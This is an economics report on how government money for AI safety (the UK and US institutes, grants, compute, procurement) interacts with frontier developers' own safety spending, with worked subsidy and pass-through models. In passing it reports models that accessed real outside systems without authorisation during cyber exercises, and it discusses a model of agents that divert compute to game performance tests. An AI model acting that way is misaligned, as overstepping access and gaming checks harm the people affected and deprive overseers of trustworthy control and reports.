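# Government funding of AI safety research and the quality of safety work at commercial frontier developers

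## What governments pay for and how large the sums are

AI safety research is the study of how AI models cause harm and how to prevent it. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to act as their developers and users intend (alignment), and building safeguards and monitors around them. Much of this work happens at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Governments also pay for some of it. Britain and the United States each run an institute that tests new models, public grants support researchers outside the companies, and government departments buy AI from the developers.

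Whether public money improves the developers' own safety work depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a government pays a developer £10 million to test whether its next model can help build biological weapons. The developer had already set aside £40 million for such tests, because it fears a scandal and its customers ask about the risk. It might now do £50 million worth of testing. Or it might still do £40 million worth and put the £10 million it has saved into a larger model, a lower price or profit. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened, because the developer hands over the promised test results either way.

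Safety effort is the staff time and compute (computing power) that a developer devotes to making its models less likely to cause harm, and the delay it accepts to do so. In 2026, for example, Anthropic put off the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, according to its share prospectus (The Indian Express, 2026). Safety quality is how well the resulting models and safeguards prevent harm. Effort influences quality but doesn't guarantee it. In the same prospectus, Anthropic describes cybersecurity exercises in which a misconfigured test environment left internet access open and four of its models got into real outside systems without authorisation. The exercises were part of the company's effort to test its models, but they caused some harm themselves. Capability work is research and training meant to make models more able, whatever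 its effect on safety.

Additionality is the amount of safety effort that exists only because of the public money. If the developer in the example spends £46 million on testing where it would have spent £40 million, the additionality is £6 million. The other £4 million of the government's £10 million payment replaces money the developer would have spent on testing anyway, which is called crowding out. If G is the payment, S₁ what the developer spends in total and S₀ what it would have spent with no payment, additionality is S₁ − S₀ and the share crowded out is 1 − (S₁ − S₀)/G, here 40 per cent. An auditor can check G and S₁ but not S₀, which nobody observes and which the developer has good reason to understate.

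Fungibility is how easily money or compute given for one purpose frees the recipient's own resources for another. If a government gives a developer chip time that it must use for testing, the developer can comply and still move the chips it had reserved for testing to training.

Pass-through is the share of a subsidy that reaches buyers as a lower price or a better product, while the seller keeps the rest. A developer that receives £10 million towards its testing costs, cuts its customers' bills by £3 million and improves nothing has a pass-through of 30 per cent. Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above cost without losing most of its customers. A developer has it if businesses keep paying for its model when a similar one is cheaper. It is unclear how much market power the frontier developers have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third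 quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, and sees this as a possible sign of pressure from cheaper rivals. But $600 million is under 4 per cent of the third quarter's $17 billion of revenue, and the company still made an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, which excludes stock-based pay and charges for charitable donations. Anthropic therefore seems to have some market power, though competitors limit what it can charge.

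The form of a payment also affects a developer's incentives. A lump-sum payment, such as £10 million for a year's testing programme, is fixed whatever the recipient does with it. A marginal payment grows with each unit of work or quality delivered. Paying a developer £50,000 for every serious flaw it finds and repairs, for example, makes the next repair more profitable, which a lump sum does not.

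### Four channels

Most of the money that the British and US governments set aside specifically for testing frontier models goes to their own institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These institutes don't pay developers, but they do test some of their models for free. This is a kind of subsidy, and it could in principle lead developers to do less testing themselves.

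Governments spend much less on grants to outside researchers. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, published in March 2025 by DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, announced AISI's first grant programme. The programme had £5 million and was open to researchers anywhere in the world. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the fund could support 25 projects at the maximum grant.

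Governments spend far more through contracts with developers, but chiefly to buy models for their own work, as the Pentagon has done. The £10 million testing contract would also belong in this category, but neither country's published plans include one, or any other payment to a frontier developer specifically to make or prove its model safe. Alignment work might still be part of a larger contract without being listed separately. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists items from chip design to mayors' offices, but none that pays a frontier developer for alignment or evaluation work. The closest is an extra £60 million for a research procurement scheme that covers healthcare as well as "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, puts research procurement at £80 million and describes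 it as help for British companies, particularly small and growing ones. In the US, the budget plans fund CAISI to do the testing itself.

The remaining channel is subsidised compute and tax relief. America's National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. MacKenzie reported in *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS* that the House of Representatives had passed a spending bill with $30 million for it. The resource's supporters intend it largely as a counterweight to the frontier developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored a bill to put the resource into law, as worrying that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

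Tax relief on research does reach developers and could be worth a good deal to them, but it is the least targeted of these forms of support. A general research deduction is worth the same to a company whether its researchers work on safeguards or on a more capable model, and it is worth nothing until the company has taxable profit to deduct it from. The relief may well support safety work, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

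These sums are small compared with what the same governments spend on AI for other purposes. Britain's public research funder has a four-year, £1.6 billion AI strategy, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. That averages £400 million a year, about six times AISI's annual budget. The $5 billion U.S. pledge reported in Kovac's (2026) *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* is 500 times CAISI's current annual funding.

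### Budgets in late 2026

AISI is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. It received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to the newspaper Mint. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million. When HM Treasury announced the money, it did not say how many years it would cover, so the sum cannot be added to the annual budget.

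The £120 million came in a larger package, and techUK counts more than £415 million of it as spending on AI security. Most of that funds work other than testing frontier models, including £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical computer systems. These programmes may be worthwhile, but they protect the country from what people might do with AI and do not change the models themselves. The Budget also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

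CAISI is far smaller. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and allowed "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre also received $10 million in each of the previous two years.

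Hardly anyone in Washington defends that figure, and several larger ones have been proposed. Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, though Obernolte called the sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know what the centre would need. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 in a draft of a broader law, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *NIST Budget Update*, by the agency's budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), sets out the administration's request to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million from a present level it lists as $11.0 million. The same budget would cut NIST as a whole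 by more than half.

None of this money is available yet, because an authorisation only permits spending and CAISI gets funds when Congress passes an appropriation. Fiscal year 2027 began in October without an appropriation for most of the government, and agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, but the proposal's summary gives no separate figure for CAISI.

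### The developers' side of the ledger

Anthropic is the natural developer to compare these budgets with because it disclosed its finances in October 2026 in order to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express reported that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. That spending averages about $2.06 million an hour, so CAISI's budget for a whole year would cover a little under five hours of it.

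The comparison is already out of date. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That is about $4.5 million an hour, so CAISI's annual budget would cover a little over two hours. The table shows the equivalent times for the other yearly budgets and proposals, with pounds converted at the late October rate of about $1.34 given in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

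| Yearly sum | Hours of Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2026 | The same, third quarter of 2026 | Source of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026: $10 million | 5 | 2 | FedScoop |
| CAISI, House committee bill: $20 million | 10 | 4 | Roll Call |
| CAISI, administration request: $28 million | 14 | 6 | Gates and Szakal |
| AISI, current budget: £66 million (about $88 million) | 43 | 20 | Mint |
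| CAISI, draft Great American AI Act: $100 million | 49 | 22 | FedScoop |

The comparison in hours is of limited use because the compute bill pays for training models and running them for customers, and a testing agency needs to do neither on that scale. Anthropic's spending on safety would be a better comparison, but the reported figures do not separate it from the rest.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.24 billion. If the US government had paid the company $100 million directly, that would have added 0.3 per cent. A company of that size will not reorganise its research for such a sum. If payments on this scale change anything, they will change single decisions, such as whether a team runs one more round of tests before release.

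Compute may be different, because developers are short of it. In the third quarter Anthropic took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that pays a premium for chips would value public compute highly, but it would also have the strongest motive to move its own chips from testing to training once the public ones arrived.

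Developers also subsidise government work. In the largest British arrangement of 2026 between the government and frontier developers over AI security, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the country's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million of model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using their models. That is more than the £165 million the government is putting into the whole biosecurity initiative, and about three years of AISI's regular budget. The gift will probably cost the companies less than £200 million, because "up to" allows for a smaller amount and, if they value the credits at their selling price, the figure includes their profit margin. The credits are for work such as detecting biological threats, according to Eastern Eye, so they add nothing directly to the testing of the companies' own models.

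### The missing measurements

Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking", according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This makes it hard to tell what these small public budgets have done for safety effort so far. The report relied instead on economic theory and studies from other fields. Training a model costs a great deal once, and each further use costs little. In competitive markets with this cost structure, where products also gain value as more people use them, firms tend to invest too little in safety. Developers also have less reason to pay for prevention because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on others.

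Those are reasons to expect too little safety effort, but they don't establish whether a subsidy would raise it, by how much, or what the developer would do with the money instead. The best evidence on these questions comes from research grants to ordinary companies and from providers, meaning private sellers of publicly paid services outside AI, such as hospitals and insurers. Whether this evidence applies to AI is debatable, because an AI developer's computing bill, unlike a hospital's, can double in a few months.

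The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), does not appear to close the gap. Its discussion of market failures is still based on developers' incentives and cites no direct study of what they invest in safety. Bengio and colleagues do report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how developers plan to manage risks as their models become more capable, and that most such initiatives remain voluntary. The number of frameworks does not show how much staff time and compute companies devote to carrying them out, or whether public money helped fund that work.

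## The case that public money raises safety effort

Without direct measurements, the case for paying frontier developers has to start from economic theory. It has four premises. First, some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who neither built nor bought it. Second, much of what a developer learns about safety also helps its rivals. Third, for both reasons, developers spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Fourth, developers will do more safety work if a government makes it cheaper. The first two premises are fairly secure. The fourth matters most for policy, and it depends a good deal on whom the government pays and how.

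### Harm to outsiders

When a product hurts the people who buy it, some notice and stop buying it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such cases product accidents and argues that the market does a lot to prevent them. One of his examples is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Businesses hesitate to give important work to an unreliable model, so a developer that solved the problem would take customers from its rivals. Developers therefore have good reason to work on hallucination without public funding.

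Developers have less commercial reason to prevent harm to third parties. If someone uses a model to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, the user gets what he wanted, the developer keeps a subscriber, and the classmate is harmed. Bengio and colleagues use such imagery as an example of market failure, because the cost of developing the product does not include all the harm it does to society. Courts could correct this by making developers pay damages. But it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders and users share the responsibility, so it is unclear how well existing liability law will work.

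The market may not protect customers that well either. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that AI companies neglect research on harms from systems already in use. It cites lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI over "addictive-by-design" bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. Character.AI isn't a frontier developer, but the example shows a gap in Trout's argument. Competition discourages faults that drive customers away, but a product can also harm customers while keeping them coming back, as the lawsuits allege happened to these teenagers.

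*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that market prices only partly restrain harm that spreads through the whole economy. In the paper's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent uses some of it for the firm's business and diverts the rest to a task the owner never authorised, such as passing a performance test without writing software that works. When agents divert a lot, useful computing power becomes scarce and firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful work earns more. Because profit is part of the agent's objective, these higher earnings give it an incentive to divert less.

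Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely it is that some event destroys part of everyone's output. If X is total diversion, the probability of the event is 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. Each firm is too small to affect X noticeably, so it treats the probability as fixed when it decides how much AI capacity to install, even though the firms' decisions together determine it. In Pinter's numerical illustration, the last unit of capacity that firms install costs 0.200 and benefits society by 0.141, and a planner would install 14 per cent less capacity.

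This result concerns too much AI capacity at firms that use AI agents, whether or not they train them. But the same reasoning applies to a developer deciding how long to test a model before release. If a failure would hurt the whole economy, the developer bears a small part of the loss but the full cost of the delay.

The size of the effect is unknown. Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values, and their central values imply a yearly probability of a common loss between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, with little extra diversion as a result. Two of the 36 further scenarios they supplied imply probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Estimates from language models are weak evidence, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because when the model includes two industries, extra AI capacity in one can reduce diversion in the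 other by enough to lower total diversion.

### Findings that rivals can use

A developer that spends a year learning how to detect deception in its models can't easily keep the benefit to itself. Staff change jobs, papers circulate, and a rival can copy the method that worked without repeating the experiments that failed. Trout cites economic research finding that such spillovers are more common for intangible assets, like algorithms, than for other kinds. Exploratory research also costs the same however many customers a developer has, so as more rivals divide the market, each has fewer sales to cover the expense.

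Suppose a new monitoring technique would cost £10 million to develop and would save each of five developers £4 million in accident costs. Together they would save £20 million, but no single developer will pay £10 million to save £4 million. They could split the cost at £2 million each, but each would do better by letting the other four pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes this temptation to free-ride on others' safety investments and adds that the parties often cannot credibly commit to cooperate. With a £7 million grant, one developer would pay only £3 million to save £4 million, so it would do research that would not otherwise have happened.

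Now suppose that the technique also makes the model more useful, so that it is worth £12 million to the company that develops it. The company would have paid for it anyway, so the grant only replaces the company's own money. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, is close to this second case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, and it spread to their rivals. Despite this very large spillover, developers kept paying to refine the method, because customers like models that do what they ask.

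Trout accepts that much safety research consists of improvements of this sort, but his argument for public money concerns exploratory work, such as designing systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, controlling models that their developers don't trust, and working out what happens inside a neural network. These fields were at most about five years old when he wrote, and some were much younger, so plenty of basic research remains. For such research, he writes, "Public grants remain essential". Trout works for an AI insurance company and would like the law to require developers to insure against catastrophes, perhaps with one insurer that also does the research, so his support for grants is not self-interested. But his argument doesn't require the grant to go to a developer, because a university that published the monitoring technique would help all five companies just as much.

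### How large the shortfall is

Outside harm and spillovers push safety spending down, but competition can push it up. Trout's review of the theory of product liability includes models in which firms with very similar products take customers from one another by being safer, and spend more on safety than is efficient. These models describe ordinary consumer products, and they may well apply to hallucinations. They seem less likely to apply to the risk that an AI model helps a stranger build a weapon, since the buyer gains little from a safeguard against other users.

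Trout himself thinks developers neglect rare catastrophes in particular. He cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70 per cent said the field should give safety research more priority. When the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems like biased decisions, about as many experts wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more". This difference fits Trout's view, but the survey covers researchers' preferences and not companies' spending.

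Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it. In most of his model's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1 per cent is more than $300 billion a year, or about 30,000 times CAISI's current budget.

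*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a still larger figure. The term "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Even at a risk of about 1 per cent, the paper concludes, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate it. The paper contrasts this with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and calls the underinvestment "colossal".

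That may be right, but neither calculation shows that a government should pay developers more. Publications are a poor guide to spending, since developers don't publish everything they do. And people's willingness to pay is for a reduction in risk, so, as Jones notes, how much spending is justified depends on how effectively it reduces that risk.

### What a subsidy changes

Pinter's model shows that more safety work isn't always better. In one version, firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. If every firm verifies more while keeping the same AI capacity, agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for staff, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. Firms may already buy too much verification or too little, depending on how serious the common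 risk is. But welfare rises if firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. So in this model the safest subsidy comes with less spending on capacity, which governments may find hard to arrange.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, addresses subsidies more directly. In this model one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency pays for this in fines or lost reputation. The developer doesn't. But both of them can give the model more safety training, and they act in this order:

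1. The developer chooses n, the amount of safety training it does, measured in training examples.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client chooses k, the number of examples it adds from its own data.
4. The clients compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Each unit a client sells costs it a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the number of the client's own safety training examples and n is the number of the developer's. No amount of safety training can remove a, while b is the size of the avoidable accident costs and β is how quickly they fall as training increases. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general training carries over to the client's task. If ρ is 0.5, then 1,600 examples from the developer help a travel agency as much as 40 of its own, because 40 is the square root of 1,600. The developer's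 examples are less relevant to each client, but all clients benefit from the same ones.

Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with the clients. Each has a target level of safety, k_m, at which one more example would cost as much as it saves in accidents. The target equals (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is what an example costs the client and A is how strongly the client's profit depends on its costs. The client counts what the developer has already contributed and makes up the difference:

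k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The zero is there because a client can't do a negative amount of training. If the developer has already passed the target, the client adds nothing.

The developer anticipates this. It suffers no direct loss from accidents, so it gains from safety only through the fee. A safer model is worth more to the client, and the developer's bargaining power, φ, determines what share of that added value it can charge for. But the developer has to pay for the training before bargaining starts, and by then the client has no need to cover the whole cost. The clients together might be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates alone. This gives the developer a reason to underinvest that is separate from harm to outsiders.

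The total that results, counting both the developer's contribution and the client's, is

max(n_b^ρ, k_m, 1)

where n_b is the amount of training the developer would choose if clients did none. The 1 stands for whatever safety the model has before anyone adds to it. In other words, the total is either the clients' target or the developer's own preferred level, whichever is higher.

### A worked example

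Suppose the clients' target k_m is 100 and the developer initially contributes 40, so each client adds 60. The government then pays a third of the cost of each of the developer's training examples. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer raises its contribution to 60. Each client cuts its own from 60 to 40 in response, so the total is still 100. The table shows the effects of larger subsidies.

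| Share of the developer's training cost that the government pays | Developer's examples, n | Developer's contribution, n^ρ | Each client's contribution, k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 33 per cent | 3,600 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 per cent | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 per cent | about 15,900 | 126 | 0 | 126 |

A subsidy of up to 60 per cent does not improve safety. It moves safety work from clients to the developer, which saves the clients money and lets the developer charge them more. Above 60 per cent, the clients have no safety work left to cut, so further subsidy makes the model safer. At 80 per cent, avoidable accident costs are about a fifth lower than with no subsidy.

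The second row shows that a subsidy can look successful in the developer's accounts even though the travel agencies' chatbots make exactly as many mistakes as before. If each example costs £1, the developer spends £1,600 before the subsidy. Afterwards it does £3,600 worth of training, of which the government pays £1,200 and the developer £2,400. Additionality is £2,000 on a payment of £1,200, so the public money has drawn in private money instead of crowding it out.

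In the first two rows, it would be better to pay the clients. They decide whether to add one more example, so lowering their costs raises the target. If the government pays 36 per cent of their training costs, k_m rises from 100 to 125 and the total rises with it, which improves safety. But the developer does less than half as much training as before, because its training now saves the clients less money and so earns it a smaller fee.

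Once clients have stopped training, the government should subsidise the developer instead, because that would raise the total straight away. In the last row of the table, the developer contributes 126 and the clients' target is still 100, so the government would have to pay more than 37 per cent of the clients' costs before any of them added an example.

It is unclear which case is closer to frontier AI. A developer with many clients has more reason to do all the training itself, because each training example lets it charge every client slightly more. But general training may do little for a specialised task, in which case clients will still do some of their own. The answer probably depends on the risk. A travel agency will check what its chatbot says about refunds, but is unlikely to check whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen.

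All the subsidies in the example are marginal payments. A lump sum would not change the most profitable n, so in this model it would affect safety only if it kept an unprofitable developer in business or came with a contract for more testing than the developer would have chosen.

A government could instead raise the fines for accidents, which doesn't use public money. In Tsoy's model, higher fines increase b and raise the total whether or not clients are still training. But fines lower profits, which may slow the adoption of AI, whereas subsidies raise both profits and safety investment. Fines also require proof of who caused the accident, which is difficult for many AI harms.

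### Bargaining power

In Tsoy's model, bargaining power leads the developer to invest more in safety. It gives the developer a larger share of what safety is worth to its clients, and that share is the developer's only reason to invest. People often assume the opposite, that market power lowers quality because a company has little reason to please customers who can't leave.

In the formulas for the developer's choice, more bargaining power works like a subsidy. Suppose φ is 0.30 in the first row of the table. If it rises to 0.45, the developer's contribution goes from 40 to 60, as it did when the government paid a third of the cost. The total doesn't change, because clients cut back again. The total begins to rise only when φ passes 0.75, and it reaches about 110 when φ is at its maximum of 1. More bargaining power never lowers the developer's contribution, but it makes the model safer only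 if clients have stopped contributing.

In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several developers, market power that comes from a lack of rivals lets a developer charge more but gives it no more reason to make its model safe. A client can threaten to switch to another model, which lowers the fee but doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety. The sketch assumes that switching is costly. If it were free, price competition would leave the developers with no profit from their clients, and they would exit the market.

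The result also assumes that clients will pay more for a safer model because they know how much training the developer has done. Real clients often don't know this. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but that much of this stays undisclosed. Even a developer with great bargaining power can't charge for safety that its clients can't observe. Public testing might therefore help in a way this analysis doesn't capture, by giving clients a reason to pay for the developer's safety work.

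Evidence from outside AI is mixed. Trout reports that a 1986 study found that industries with fewer, larger firms invested more in pollution control, but that later work contradicted this finding.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's model doesn't include rivals copying one another's findings, so it can't support the spillover argument. Even the version with several developers covers only fees and switching. The model also assumes that clients are all alike and that access to AI doesn't let one client drive the others out of business. Neither assumption is reliable in an industry that changes this quickly.

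In the main version the developer isn't liable for accidents, but an appendix considers what happens if it is. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from clients to the developer, the developer passes it back through higher fees, and safety investment stays the same. New liability on top of the old makes each accident more expensive, which encourages training, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. The first effect outweighs the second if training can prevent most of the accidents.

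The main version counts harm to other people only when it costs a client money. Another appendix adds the uncompensated harm that accidents do to consumers. This strengthens the case for safety spending if training can prevent most of the harm. But safer models are also cheaper to use, so clients sell more, and any harm that training can't prevent grows with sales. If that harm is large enough, the best level of safety investment is lower than in the main version.

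Tsoy's most serious omission is catastrophic risk. The paper deals with ordinary errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer as training data increases. The risk of a model escaping control or helping to start a pandemic may not fall in the same way. These catastrophic risks are behind the enormous sums in Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)*, and Trout thinks developers neglect them. Clients also do very little about them, so they look like the case where paying the developer works, but the formula behind that conclusion was built for ordinary chatbot errors.

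## The case that the money is absorbed

Someone can accept that developers spend too little on safety and still think paying them is a poor remedy. Economists who study taxes and subsidies find that a seller with market power usually gains from a payment tied to its sales, and often keeps part of it instead of cutting its price. Some people who work on AI safety object instead that developers already do as much safety work as suits their business, so outside money for the same work only lets them spend their own money on other things.

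### How a monopolist splits a subsidy

Suppose a single developer sells access to its model by the unit. At a price of p, buyers take 100 − p units, and each unit costs the developer 40 to supply. Its profit is

(p − 40)(100 − p)

Profit is highest at a price of 70, halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys. At that price, the developer sells 30 units and makes 900.

Now the government pays the developer 10 for every unit it sells. The developer's cost per unit falls to 30, and the most profitable price is halfway between 30 and 100, which is 65. Buyers pay 5 less than before. Counting the subsidy, the developer receives 75 for each unit, 5 more than before.

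The even split doesn't depend on these numbers. If demand is a straight line that reaches zero at price a, and each unit costs c, the most profitable price is (a + c)/2. A subsidy of s changes it to (a + c − s)/2, so the price falls by half the subsidy. Each sale now earns the developer 10 more, so it wants to sell more, but to attract new buyers it has to cut the price for existing ones too.

The result is the same if the government pays the buyers instead. If they received 10 for each unit, they would buy 110 − p units at a posted price of p. The developer would raise the posted price to 75, and the buyers would again pay 65 of their own money. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) shows that this equivalence holds under perfect competition, under monopoly and in a wide range of models between the two.

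The split in the price understates the developer's gain, because the developer also sells more. A subsidy that costs the government 350 raises the developer's profit by 325, from 900 to 1,225, and buyers gain about 163. Together, these gains exceed the public cost because a monopolist sells too little without a subsidy, and the subsidy partly corrects that. A subsidy can therefore be worth paying even if it makes the seller much richer.

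### Competition and the shape of demand

If many developers sold identical models at a constant cost of 40, competition would hold the price at 40, and a subsidy of 10 would lower it to 30, so buyers would get the whole subsidy. With only a few rivals, buyers would get part of it. When n equal firms compete by choosing how much to sell, and the demand curve is a straight line, Weyl and Fabinger's formula gives a pass-through of n/(n + 1), or 75 per cent for three firms.

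These figures assume that a developer can always serve another customer at the same cost. If it can't, sellers may keep much of a subsidy even in a competitive market, where pass-through is

1/(1 + ε_D/ε_S)

Here ε_D is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent, and ε_S is the percentage by which supply grows. If demand changes by 1 per cent and supply by a quarter of 1 per cent, buyers get 20 per cent of the subsidy. A weak supply response may matter for AI, because developers are short of computing power. More competition might not help buyers either. *Does competition increase pass-through?* finds that if costs rise even modestly with output, more intense competition reduces pass-through, at least in the normal case where it is below 100 per cent.

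The shape of demand also matters. In each row of this table, a monopolist with a constant cost of 40 charges 70 before the government offers a subsidy of 10.

| Demand | How buyers respond to a higher price | Price with the subsidy | Developer receives per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Each increase of 1 loses the same number of sales | 65 | 75 |
| Exponential | Each increase of 1 loses the same percentage of sales | 60 | 70 |
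| Constant elasticity | Each increase of 1 per cent loses the same percentage of sales | 52.5 | 62.5 |

In the last row, the price falls by more than the subsidy. The developer earns less on each unit but sells almost twice as many, so its profit still rises.

It is unclear which row best describes AI. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through tends to be higher for niche products that some people value far more than others, and lower for practical ones that save every buyer about the same amount. A frontier model could be either, depending on whether the buyer wants help with original research or with routine letters.

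### Whether a lower price is the aim

The government may not want lower prices. In the first example, use rises from 30 units to 35. If every unit carries the same small risk to outsiders, the subsidy increases the expected harm by a sixth, and the increase would have been larger if the developer had passed on the full 10.

Suppose instead that the government pays 10 per unit only if the developer screens each request for signs of weapons work, and that screening costs 10. The developer's net cost is still 40 and its price is still 70. All the money goes on screening, so neither buyers nor the developer gain from it.

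But if the developer was already screening, and the original 40 included the cost of screening, the payment lowers its costs by 10. The price falls by 5 and the developer keeps the other 5. The argument about prices therefore applies to safety money only to the extent that the developer would have done the work anyway.

In those cases, the developer may keep even more than half of the money. A test for biological weapons risk costs about the same however many customers the model has. If a developer had already planned such a test and the government pays £10 million towards it, the most profitable price for the model doesn't change, so customers gain nothing and the developer has £10 million to spend as it likes.

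### When the fee rises by more than the subsidy

In these examples the developer can change only its price. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, also let it choose how open to be. Openness here means the information, tools and rights that a developer gives other companies so that they can adapt its model. Their model has one developer, one client that builds an application, and a rival developer that arrives later:

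1. The developer chooses either a high or a low fee per unit of use, and a level of openness.
2. The client decides how much work to put into adapting the model. A better application attracts more use.
3. The rival offers its own model at the low fee.
4. The client stays or switches, then adapts the model it has chosen.

Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, which increases use. But published tools and documentation also make it easier to move to the rival. Experience with the first model encourages the client to stay, because a client that has learned the model's quirks can adapt it more easily next time. The client stays when kQ is at least as large as η, where Q is the amount of use in the first period, k is the strength of this learning and η is openness.

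This leaves the developer three strategies worth considering. When learning is weak, it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the client leave, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When learning is stronger, it may choose Defend, which keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the client. When learning is stronger still, it may choose Dominate, which combines the low fee with more openness than Defend. The low fee encourages use, and the experience gained through use keeps the client from leaving.

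Now the government pays the client a fixed sum for each unit of use, while the developer still receives its full fee. The subsidy increases use under every strategy, but a developer charging the high fee earns more from each additional unit. Some developers that would have chosen Dominate therefore switch to Defend.

In the paper's illustration, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. A developer that switches raises its fee by 1.7, more than three times the subsidy. The table applies the paper's formulas with k set to 0.185.

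| | No subsidy (Dominate) | Subsidy of 0.5 (Defend) |
|---|---|---|
| Client's net payment per unit, first period | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Openness, out of a maximum of 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use, first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Use, second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Developer's profit | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Client's profit | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Benefit to users | 42.8 | 35.2 |

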